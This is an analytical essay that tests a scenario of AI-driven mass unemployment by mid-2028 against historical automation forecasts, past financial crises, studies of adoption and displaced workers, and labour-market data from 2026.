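Link 3 failed in all four forecasts about the whole economy. Total employment recovered each time, although many displaced workers did badly. This record is a reason to start with a low probability for link 3, but how low is hard to say. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts before dividing successes by attempts. With no successes in four attempts, it gives 1/6, or about 17%.

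The estimate depends on how one counts the past forecasts. Leontief and Rifkin wrote about the same country, the same computers and largely the same decades, and the Ad Hoc Committee worried about the automation that Wiener had described. If the four forecasts amount to only two independent trials, the rule gives 25%. If one instead counts all four and adds the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, and an American scare about automation in 1927, it gives 12.5%. All of these are estimates of the probability that the forecast ever comes true, with no allowance for a deadline of mid-2028.

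Hindsight also skews the list, since these warnings are famous partly because they failed. American coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, but a correct forecast of that loss would not appear in a collection of failed automation forecasts. A list of confident reassurances would look different. The imaginary horse commission of 1907 would have been wrong to offer reassurance, even though it had a longer and better record behind it than today's optimists do.

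A more basic objection is that AI may differ in kind from power looms and mainframe computers. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others for people to move into. If mass unemployment follows only when a technology can also do the replacement jobs, the forecasts of 1949 to 1995 were bound to fail. Their failure would be no evidence about what happens when such a technology arrives, because people who expect a crisis in that case and people who don't would both have predicted it.

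That objection is logically sound, but people have made it before. Wiener told Reuther that machines would now replace workers' judgement as well as their energy. Leontief wrote in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because computers were taking over the functions of the human nervous system. Both thought history no longer applied because the new machines could think, but the machines took over much less thinking than people had feared. The case that AI agents are different is far stronger, since they already do work that no earlier machine could attempt. Still, a defender of the 2028 scenario has to show that these agents can do the jobs to which displaced workers would move, including those where customers prefer a person. Until someone shows that, the historical record should carry some weight in judging link 3, though less than it did ten years ago.

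### The opposite mistake

Anyone who discounted every bold claim about AI because of these failures would have made poor forecasts over the last two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups and by Todd himself. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

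Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

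Revenue also exceeded forecasts, though the surprise was smaller. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, the aggressive scenario discussed earlier, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was slower than in the scenario.

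AI Forecast Ledger has settled five prominent predictions, and only one came true. This seems to contradict Todd, but the two sources cover different kinds of forecasts. The Ledger collects the most prominent public claims, which usually have very short deadlines, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's panels answered set questions about benchmarks and revenue. Todd also found a rule that reconciles the two records. Anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months did pretty well. Predictions in this field that miss their deadlines often come true later.

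The forecasters were much more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there have been none. They may have been right for the wrong reason. If they expected little effect on employment because they expected weak AI, then seeing strong AI with little effect should surprise them, and it suggests that the path from capability to layoffs is longer or weaker than they assumed. The effects could also still be coming. In either case, a reader who has raised the probability of link 1 because of Todd's results should not raise the probabilities of links 2 to 4 by the same amount. Revenue is the exception, because it shows that firms are buying AI, which is half of link 2.

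Todd scored his own forecasts, and they covered a short period of unusually fast AI progress. A forecaster who overcorrects now could easily make the opposite error if progress slows.

### Two cascades that happened

Some economic cascades have been real. Between 1929 and 1933, American unemployment rose from about 3% to about 25% as unpaid debts spread losses through the economy. When prices and incomes fell, farmers, firms and homeowners could not repay their loans. Their banks lost money, and savers, who had no federal insurance, had reason to withdraw their deposits before others did. Banks had tied up those deposits in long-term loans, so they could raise cash only by calling in loans and selling assets for whatever they could get. This bankrupted more borrowers and lowered prices further. Around 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter, which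 raised the real burden of fixed debts by about a third.

In 2008 the runs took place mostly out of public view. Investment banks held mortgage securities and paid for them with loans that they had to renew every few days, often overnight. A bank with $100 of securities might have $4 of its own money and $96 of overnight loans. If its lenders become nervous and insist that it fund 10% of its holdings itself, its $4 will support only $40 of securities. The bank has to sell the other $60 at once, even if no mortgage borrower has defaulted. Its sales lower the price of everybody else's securities, and other lenders then become nervous too.

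The 2008 financial crisis spread very fast, through tight coupling in Perrow's sense. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. The next day a money market fund that had lent to Lehman announced that its shares, which investors treated as cash, were worth 97 cents on the dollar. Investors pulled their money out of similar funds, which had been lending to ordinary companies. By the end of that week the US Treasury had to guarantee the whole money market fund industry. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue on 3 October, four days after voting it down. That was quick for a legislature, but US unemployment still rose from 5.0% in December 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009.

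That is a rise of five percentage points in 22 months. The 2028 memo has unemployment rising at almost the same pace, by about six points in 28 months. That speed is therefore not absurd for a modern economy, but in 2008 it took a run on the financial system to produce it. In the memo, the recession begins before any lender is in trouble, so lost wages have to drive most of the early downturn. Investors in the memo's private credit funds can't rush to withdraw their money either, so Citrini and Shah have insurance regulators' new capital rules force the sales that frightened lenders forced in 2008. That could happen, but regulators can delay or soften a rule, while an overnight lender has every reason not to wait.

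Shocks that involved little short-term debt have spread less. When internet shares collapsed after March 2000, the Nasdaq lost 78%, but unemployment peaked at only 6.3%. Most of the losses fell on shareholders, who had no right to demand their money back. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic pushed unemployment from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months, a far greater shock to wages than anything in the memo. Congress replaced much of the lost income within weeks, the Federal Reserve supported lenders, and no chain of defaults followed. However, people replaced by AI would not expect to be called back, as many of those workers did.

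### Krugman's missing example

In his essay comparing the February sell-off to a panic over Martians, Krugman also pointed out that technology has quickly destroyed whole industries, hurting investors and workers. Video rental, for example, was everywhere in 2005 and gone a few years later. But he could not think of a case in which this kind of disruption had caused a financial or economic crisis. He noted that the technology boom of the 1990s brought a recession only when it ended.

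Older history supports the distinction in his last point. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell the bonds of a railway it was financing, and a panic and a long depression followed. Railways were a disruptive technology, but the damage came from investors who had borrowed to build too many of them, not from canal workers losing their jobs. History therefore offers a better precedent for an AI crisis caused by a failed investment boom than for one caused by mass layoffs. However, a forecast of an investment crash is a different forecast, and it could come true because AI fell short of expectations.

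American farming between the wars is the closest case to a counterexample. Tractors raised output, and land that had grown oats for horses could grow food for people. Crop prices were low, many farmers had borrowed heavily to buy land during the First World War, and thousands of rural banks failed before 1929. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has argued that rising farm productivity helped cause the Depression, because farmers whose incomes had collapsed could neither buy factory goods nor afford to move. But prices fell mainly because wartime demand had ended, so technology was at most one of several causes, and any contribution it made came through farmers' debts.

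The lack of a clear example would be stronger evidence if any past disruption had been as large and fast as the one in the memo. Video rental employed a tiny part of the workforce. American farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, one of the biggest displacements on record and, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, the most profound of all. About 0.3% of the country's labour force left farming each year, and most of those people found other work. In the memo, the number of unemployed people grows each year by about 2.5% of the labour force. No new technology has displaced people at anything like that rate, so we can't learn from history whether the economy would absorb them, though the lack of precedent does suggest that the rate is improbable.

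Krugman allowed one exception. AI could cause a recession if the firms and workers who lost from it were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for that, but Citrini and Shah claim it is true of software companies financed by private credit funds and of well-paid workers with large mortgages. The losers in 1929 and 2008 were also in this position. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and much of it is about how much the likely losers from AI owe and how soon their lenders could demand repayment, both of which can be measured.

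## Studies of adjustment: slow adoption and slow recovery

No new technology has ever displaced people as fast as AI does in the 2028 memo, partly because firms usually take years to change how they work. An adjustment friction is anything that makes firms, workers, prices or governments slow or costly to change. Frictions that slow adoption delay link 2, and critics of the scenario often cite frictions as a reason for calm. But frictions can also slow workers' recovery or government action, for example by keeping a dismissed accountant out of work or holding up an aid bill in Congress, which makes the harm in links 3 and 7 worse.

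Both kinds affect unemployment. If layoffs continue at a steady rate, the number of people out of work because of AI settles at

people displaced per year × average years out of work.

If AI displaces 2 million people a year and each needs six months to find a job, unemployment rises by 1 million, or about 0.6 percentage points. If slow adoption halves the layoffs but a poor job market doubles the time it takes to find work, the increase is still 1 million. A forecaster who counts only slow adoption will therefore underestimate unemployment, while counting only the longer job searches leads to an overestimate.

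### Electricity, computers and the telephone

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of slow adoption in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed 50% only around 1920.

The main obstacle was the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts, which changed little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners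 wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. In the 1920s, after many had rebuilt, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David statistically linked about half of that rise to the new motors.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a new technology also has to redesign its processes and train its staff. Official statistics include the cost of this work but mostly omit the value of what it creates, because firms don't sell their redesigned processes. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year reorganising its work around AI, and its sales fall by 10%. Measured productivity falls, although the firm has built something valuable. When the new process starts to increase sales, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, so a graph of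 it looks like a J. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after correcting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

Weak productivity figures are poor evidence for or against link 2. They might only show that firms are still reorganising, as the J-curve describes, but they would look much the same if the technology were useless. Reorganising also takes labour, so AI could create work inside firms for a few years before it removes any.

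Even a narrow task can take a long time to automate. Inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, whose workforce once consisted mostly of operators, only started to install it in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the links between switching calls and nearly everything else the company did. AT&T had built its business around the operators and had to adapt both the business and the machines before it could replace the operators. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. AT&T had little competition for most of this period, so a firm whose rivals are adopting AI may well move faster.

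### How much people use AI at work

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on nationally representative surveys of adults aged 18 to 64, is the best regular measure of AI use at work in the United States. In August 2026, 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs. Workers as a whole, including those who didn't use it, spent 5.3% of their work hours using it and saved 2.1% of their total hours. The average user with a 40-hour week therefore spent about five hours using AI and saved about two.

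If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts and kept output the same, they would have needed about 3.4 million fewer workers, which is about a third of the rise in unemployment in the 2028 scenario. Cutting that many jobs would have been very hard because the savings are spread over tens of millions of people, and an employer who lays off an accountant to capture two saved hours a week also loses the rest of that accountant's work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. Ratings of how well AI could do a task also explain only part of the difference in how much workers use it, so evidence for link 1 only partly supports link 2.

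Other surveys give different numbers, partly because they ask different questions. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That figure includes use at home and covers adults without jobs, half of whom were weekly users. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports a two-year study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of employees said they used AI at least weekly. A forecaster tracking link 2 should use the same survey throughout, because switching could make adoption appear to double or halve.

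All these surveys ask people about their own use of AI, which is a bigger weakness for measuring agents than chatbots. They miss an agent that processes invoices overnight without anyone watching, and they miss workers whom AI has already replaced, unless those workers have found other jobs. Reported hours of use could therefore stay flat, or even fall, while automation increased.

### Testing the S-curve argument

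In its reply to the memo, Citadel Securities argued that new technologies spread along an S-curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as costs fall, and slows again when the remaining firms have less to gain. Citadel wrote that daily use of AI for work should be turning sharply upwards if mass displacement were close, but that in February 2026 it looked "unexpectedly stable".

The newer data on work largely support Citadel Securities. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers using AI in Harvard's tracker rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. By August it had fallen to 40.5%, so it had not grown in nine months. AI's share of work hours also fell from May to August, from 6.3% to 5.3%. The tracker's surveys average about 4,500 respondents, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Summer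 holidays might explain part of it, and one more survey could change this conclusion.

However, the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Citadel Securities said this kind of upward turn was missing, but its test was about use at work, and the poll covers all use. People may be forming habits at home that they will take to work, as many did with smartphones, or they may just be using AI for recipes and homework.

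The S-curve itself is a weaker argument than the data, because it implies that growth will slow but not when. On the standard S-curve, the odds (here, work hours with AI divided by work hours without it) grow by the same factor every year. An S-curve that starts with AI used in 5.3% of work hours in August 2026 would reach 17% by June 2028 if the odds doubled every year, and 42% if they doubled every six months. The maximum share of workers who will ever use AI is also unknown. If it is only half, adoption is nearly complete, but if it is almost all, adoption is close to its fastest phase.

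The number of users could also level off while each user or agent does far more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue surged while the share of American workers using AI showed no lasting growth. Some of that revenue comes from consumers and other countries, but the surge probably also reflects heavier use by firms that had already adopted AI.

### Could AI agents spread faster than earlier technologies?

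The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They expected especially long delays, possibly decades, in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Their position has since become more specific. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the pace of technical progress.

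Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but testing them on patients takes years. They also ask whether regulators and researchers could safely shorten the tests. A forecaster should likewise ask who could remove each friction, how quickly, and what they would gain. A hospital's liability rules may last for decades, but a software company can change its approval process in a week if a competitor is taking its customers.

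Kapoor and colleagues present their view as the founding thesis of a research organisation. It is a judgement about the future that existing data can't settle. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, adoption will be very uneven. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code, but a manager who receives an agent's plan for entering the Brazilian market may need days to judge it.

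The best argument for a faster spread is that a firm needs little to start using AI. Electric motors needed new buildings, and personal computers had to reach each desk. An AI agent runs in somebody else's data centre and can often use the same software and documents as an employee. It can also help a firm reorganise, for example by writing the code that connects two old databases. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

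New firms have even less to reorganise. David noted that factories electrified soonest in growing industries that were building new plants anyway. A start-up can design its work around agents from the start and take customers from an older company, which then has to cut staff whether or not it has adopted AI. This weakens the argument from slow adoption, because surveys could show the older company's employees hardly using AI until shortly before they lost their jobs.

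Rough estimates of when generative AI will have large effects depend heavily on the precedent chosen. The IBM PC came out in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up around 1995, 14 years later. If generative AI needed a third of that time, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, its large effects would begin in the second half of 2027. Factory electrification took about 40 years, and a third of that would put the start in early 2036. Nobody has shown that firms reorganise three times faster because their employees start using a tool three times faster. But the first date falls within the scenario's deadline, so history alone doesn't rule out a rapid link 2. The flat figures for workplace use since November 2025 are better evidence against it.

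### What displaced workers lose

Slow adoption gives workers more time before a layoff, but it does little for them afterwards. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the classic study of what happens to workers after a layoff. It uses payroll records from Pennsylvania, which had a severe recession in 1982 and 1983. For the 1992 version, Jacobson and colleagues compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had worked for their employer since at least 1974.

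Firms may dismiss their weakest employees, who would have earned less anyway. Jacobson and colleagues therefore concentrated on firms that had cut their workforce by more than 30%, where people mostly lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their performance. They also followed each worker's pay for years before the layoff. Six years after the layoff, these workers still earned 25% less than they would have otherwise, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their pay had started to fall behind about three years before they left.

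Finding a new job in the same industry only partly reduced the loss. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18% to 20% less than expected six years later, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. People from finance and services lost less, about $2,500 a year five years after the layoff. The median displaced worker had earned about $23,000. This is mildly encouraging for office workers, but these people could move to other offices that still needed them, whereas in the memo AI is shrinking those offices too.

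Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, measured how the earnings men lose after a layoff vary with the unemployment rate at the time. They used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 for men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and then lost their jobs in a mass layoff. They added up each man's lost earnings over 20 years, discounting later losses by 5% a year. The average loss was worth 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

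| When the layoff happened | Average loss in the first year | Average loss 10 to 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| In an expansion | 25% of earlier earnings | About 10% |
| In a recession | 39% of earlier earnings | 15% to 20% |

These results support a moderate version of link 3. On average, displaced workers fail to find comparable pay, and their losses grow as unemployment rises. According to Davis and von Wachter, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 9% increases the average loss in the third year from 18% to 26%. Extending that trend to the memo's 10.2% unemployment gives a loss of about 29%. The memo's product manager loses 75% when her pay falls from $180,000 a year to $45,000. One person can lose that much, but a typical loss of that size would be far worse than any in these records.

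The estimates also change the calculated gain of the loop between lost wages and weak sales. In the earlier example, each of the four steps passed on 80% of the effect, giving a loop gain of 0.41. If layoffs in a recession reduce income by only 39%, and the other three steps still pass on 80%, the gain falls to 0.20. However, people who expect a permanent loss may cut their spending more than people who expect to recover soon.

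Workers who keep their jobs may also spend less. Davis and von Wachter found that Americans' worries about losing their jobs or finding new ones closely follow labour market conditions and respond quickly when the outlook worsens. Fear can therefore reduce spending before most layoffs happen, which makes link 4 faster even if link 2 is slow.

### Towns that did not recover

A displaced worker's prospects also depend on the local economy. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how the rapid growth of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 affected 722 local labour markets covering the mainland United States. They measured each market's exposure by the industries that employed its people. A town that made furniture, for instance, faced much more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. They used China's exports to eight other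 rich countries to separate China's growing strength as an exporter from changes in American demand.

For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period. Few people moved away, although economists had expected them to move or change industries, and other local employers did not make up for the lost jobs. A 2021 follow-up found that Chinese competition had levelled off around 2010, but that employment and incomes in the most exposed places were still depressed in 2019.

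Government help was small compared with the damage. For the same $1,000 of imports per worker, household income fell by about $550 a year per adult, while benefits and other public payments rose by about $58 per person. Most of that increase came from general programmes such as medical and disability benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, contributed almost nothing. Legislators had decades to help these towns and did little, whereas sudden national crises in 2008 and 2020 made them act within weeks. A slower AI transition may therefore not weaken link 7.

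Comparing places shows only whether exposed towns did worse than other towns. It leaves out the benefit of cheaper imports to consumers everywhere, and it would miss any fall in demand that affected the whole country equally. The study is therefore good evidence that workers and towns recover slowly, but it can't show whether a similar shock to office work everywhere would cause a recession.

### The operators and the women who came after them

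When AT&T finally replaced its operators, it removed one of the most common jobs for young American women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the effects between 1920 and 1940 in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Their data covered about 3,000 cities, more than 300 of which switched to mechanical exchanges in those years, according to Conversable Economist (2024). Because the cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare young women in a city that had just automated with those in similar cities that had not.

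Automation eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before. More of them worked as secretaries or in restaurants, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute, and they did not marry or have children earlier. Some of the job growth was in new kinds of work. Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through linked census records and found that ten years later they were more likely than similar women to have a lower-paid occupation or no job.

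The average effect on these women was fairly modest, partly because many women at the time left work anyway when they married, as Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* points out. The loss may have been much larger for a woman who had hoped to make a career at the exchange, one of the few places where she could.

Both sides of the AI debate can find support in this case. Total employment recovered even though a large employer had removed a major entry-level job, often quite suddenly within a city, and the recovery continued through the Depression. But a mechanical switch could not do the new jobs, whereas secretarial work, which absorbed many of the young women, is among the jobs that AI agents do best. Critics of link 3 therefore have to identify what work could absorb displaced workers this time, and its defenders have to argue that there will be no equivalent.

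Wages can also lag for much longer than one career. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution "Engels' pause". By his estimates, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12%. Most of the gains went to profits, and wages caught up later in the century. Britain's economy grew throughout the pause, so workers can do badly for two generations without a collapse in total demand. According to Lichtenberg, Allen thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

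### Slow harm is a different forecast

The frictions in these studies affect the scenario in different ways, and some of them both delay it and make its harm last longer.

| Friction | Link | Effect on timing | Effect on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms have to redesign their work around AI | 2 | Delays most layoffs, perhaps by years | Fewer layoffs a year, though the eventual total may be the same |
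| Small time savings spread over many workers | 2 | Delays layoffs until agents can take over whole jobs | Favours fewer new hires over dismissals |
| Skills that are worth less to a new employer | 3 | Starts at the layoff and can last 20 years | Larger when unemployment is high |
| Families that stay in declining towns | 3 | Keeps local employment low for a decade or more | Concentrates the losses in a few places |
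| Fear among people who still have jobs | 4 | Brings the fall in spending forward | Adds to the effect of the layoffs |
| Aid programmes that are slow or too small | 7 | Help arrives after the first rounds of layoffs | Leaves most of the lost income unreplaced |

Longer delays at firms quickly lower the chance that a forecast with a fixed date comes true. They also weaken the loop, because people displaced in the first year can find work before the next group loses their jobs. But a forecaster who lowers the probability of the 2028 scenario for this reason should usually raise the probability of slower harm.

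Suppose AI displaces 10 million established workers, each of whom needs two years to find another job. If this happens over 28 months, about 8.6 million of them are out of work at the end. That raises the unemployment rate by five percentage points, to above 9%, even without a spiral. If it happens over 15 years, the longest period van Geelen suggested, about 1.3 million are out of work at any time. That adds 0.8 points, for an unemployment rate of about 5%, which few people would call a crisis.

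In the slow case, workers' losses shrink much less than unemployment does. If Davis and von Wachter's averages applied, the 10 million displaced workers would lose earnings worth 28 million years of their old pay in the fast case and 14 million in the slow one. The true totals could differ, since these averages come from men with several years at larger firms, but losses in the slow case would still be about half as large, with less than a sixth of the extra unemployment. Someone who expects the slow case has reason to bet against 10% unemployment by mid-2028, and would learn more from tracking displaced workers' pay over several years than from the monthly unemployment rate.

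## Current data: which links have held so far?

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, nine months after Citrini published the 2028 scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028. Most of the scenario's dated statements concern 2027 and 2028, but about a dozen concern 2026, which is enough to check the start of its timetable.

### The memo's statements about 2026

The memo's clearest miss is on job openings. It forecast that they would fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier. They instead rose to 7.7 million, the most since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Even the recent low, in December 2025, was above the forecast level. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, puts it at 4.0% of all filled and vacant jobs, which is about 6.6 million openings.

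The memo implies an unemployment rate of 5.5% for late 2026, though it doesn't state one. Its figures of 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people per opening give 9.4 million unemployed people. The actual rate in October was 4.1%, which is about 7 million people, or 0.9 per opening.

In the memo's scenario, the job site Indeed also reports a sharp fall in software, finance and consulting postings in November and December. But official figures for October show that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. However, a firm can post a vacancy without filling it, and the second category includes cleaners and security guards as well as consultants.

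The memo came close on ServiceNow. In the memo, the company's shares fall 18% after the third-quarter report in October. The shares actually fell 26.5% on 29 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). The trigger was similar. The Chinese business site TMTPost reported in *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* that investors disliked a forecast that growth in the company's contract backlog would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. In the memo, growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14%. The backlog is a running total, so growth in new contracts may have slowed by more than two points.

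But the memo's explanation was that ServiceNow's customers would lay people off and cancel their licences, and the company's results don't show that. Revenue rose 20.5%, and ServiceNow raised its 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). ServiceNow also planned a much smaller staff reduction than the memo's 15% cut. CFi.CN's *ServiceNow加州裁近300人 AI转型加速优化结构* (2026) reported that the company had about 29,000 employees in January and 30,000 by August, when it was cutting nearly 300 jobs in California, and that it planned to end the year at January's level. That would be about 3% below the August figure.

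Real wages fell, as the memo predicted, though perhaps not for the reason it gave. Hourly pay rose 3.0% in a year while prices rose 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The memo attributes weak pay to AI, but the conflict with Iran had also raised energy prices.

Three of the statements concern the financial markets as a whole. The S&P 500 came close to 8,000 in October, as the memo forecast, but the Nasdaq stayed well below 30,000. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell to 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its October record, which puts that record at roughly 27,600. The memo's forecast of falling bond yields runs until about February 2027. In early December, CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still described interest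 rates as elevated.

| Forecast for 2026 | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close to 8,000 by October | Nearly right: 7,728 on 28 October | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Missed: the Composite peaked near 27,600 | The Next Web |
| Nominal GDP growth in the mid to high single digits | Right for the third quarter: 4.3% a year before adding inflation | ABC News |
| ServiceNow's new contracts grow 14%, down from 23% | Right direction: backlog growth to slow from 20.5% to 18.5% | TMTPost |
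| ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff | Missed: plan to end the year at January's level | CFi.CN |
| ServiceNow shares fall 18% | Right, and the fall was larger: 26.5% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Job openings below 5.5 million | Missed: 7.7 million | ABC News |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | Missed: about 0.9 | Calculated from ABC News |
| Office-job postings fall sharply in November and December | Open: official openings rose in October | Irwin |
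| Real wages fall | Right: pay up 3.0%, prices up 3.7% | Rainey |
| Ten-year bond yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months | Open until about February 2027 | CBS News |

Any optimist about AI might have made several of the memo's correct predictions, such as high share prices and strong growth. Its worst misses are about the labour market, where its argument differs from a forecast of an ordinary boom.

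### The November jobs report

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. According to Rainey, private employers added 6,000 jobs while governments cut 12,000. Health care gained 17,000, manufacturing 13,000 and construction 8,000. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, transport and warehousing 13,000, and retail 6,000.

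The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two can diverge. Rainey attributes the lower unemployment rate to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million in a year. The economist Guy Berger disputes the yearly figure in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January without revising earlier months. In an experimental series that does revise them, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. That is still slow growth, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Over six months, employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month and the unemployment rate fell by 0.27 points.

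One month's job figure is weak evidence because the count is so noisy. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. Anyone who took February's loss for the start of the crisis would have had to reconsider in March. The bureau's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs either way, so November's reported loss of 6,000 might really have been a gain of 90,000 or a loss of 100,000.

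The job losses by industry aren't clear evidence of AI disruption either. Hotels and restaurants would suffer if frightened office workers stopped going out, as link 4 implies, but also from high prices and interest rates, which CBS News suggested were making employers cautious.

### Link 1: AI can do far more paid work than a year ago

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

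The rise matters more to employers than the numbers alone suggest. Suppose a firm gives every project to an agent first, pays someone to check the result, and has a person redo each failure from scratch. If checking costs 20% as much as having a person do the project, and the agent itself costs almost nothing, the firm's cost as a share of the old one is

0.20 + (1 − success rate).

At a success rate of 2.5%, using the agent raises the firm's costs by 17.5%. At a success rate of 21% the firm roughly breaks even, and at 41.3% it saves 21%. On these invented costs, agents went from losing the firm money to clearly saving it money in 13 months. Firms have had little time to respond to the better agents, which is one reason not to read too much into the lack of mass layoffs so far.

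But a freelance project comes with instructions and ends in a product that the client can inspect. A product manager also has to decide which projects are worth doing and persuade colleagues to cooperate. The index is therefore strong evidence that agents can do many office tasks, but weaker evidence that they can replace office workers.

### Links 2 and 3: fewer openings for the young, but no wave of unemployment

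By August, the technology industry had laid off more people than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026). The payments company Visa planned to cut about 2,600 jobs, 7% of its staff. ServiceNow's chief executive kept staff numbers level while revenue grew by a fifth, and Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, later credited AI with letting the company shrink its workforce. If other firms follow ServiceNow, link 2 may show up mainly as reduced hiring.

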